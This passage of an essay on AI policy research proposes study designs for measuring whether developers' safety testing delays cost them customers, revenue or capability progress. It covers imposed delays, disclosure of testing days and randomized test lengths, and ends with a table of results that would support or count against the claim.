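Delays imposed from outside are useful because the company doesn't choose them. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is an example, but Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. A study would need at least ten or so comparable delays, with daily figures for usage and revenue before, during and after each, and a record of whether the company's own researchers kept their access. It would measure the usage and revenue lost to a delay, so it would bear mainly on the market version of the claim.

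Researchers would have more cases to study if developers reported how many days they spent testing each model. Ten developers that each released four models a year would add 40 releases a year to a public record. For each release, the record would need to include the days of testing, the date wide internal use began, the time required for other launch work, and the computing power used in training.

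The main difficulty is that companies may test their most capable models longest because those models are the most dangerous. Longer tests would then seem to go with better models, making caution look more helpful than it is. A researcher could look for differences in testing time that have nothing to do with the model, such as a delay caused by outside testers being busy with another company's release.

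A developer could remove the problem altogether by setting the length of testing at random. It could give half of its minor, low-risk updates two weeks of tests and the other half four, then compare launch dates, sales and progress on the next model. Major releases are too rare and too risky to randomize, so the result might not apply to them.

### Which results would count

Researchers should state what results would change their minds before they see the data. For the capability version of the hypothesis, a reasonable threshold is four weeks, which is about how long diverting 10% of computing power to safety would delay a developer.

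| Study | Result that would support the claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Companies that become less cautious then improve faster, with equal computing power | No such gain, with a margin of error small enough to rule out four weeks of progress |
| Changes of safety policy | Companies that relax their tests gain at least four weeks on companies that don't | They gain less than a week or fall further behind |
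| Disclosure laws | Covered companies test more and lose at least four weeks to similar companies | They test more and lose less than a week |
| Imposed delays | Customers who leave during a delay are still gone six months later | Usage and revenue return to their earlier trend within three months |
| Days of testing | Each extra week of tests delays the launch by about a week, and rivals keep the customers they win | Launch dates barely move, or sales recover |

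A result between these limits would leave the question open. So would a small study that found no significant difference, because with 15 observations it would almost always miss a four-week effect.
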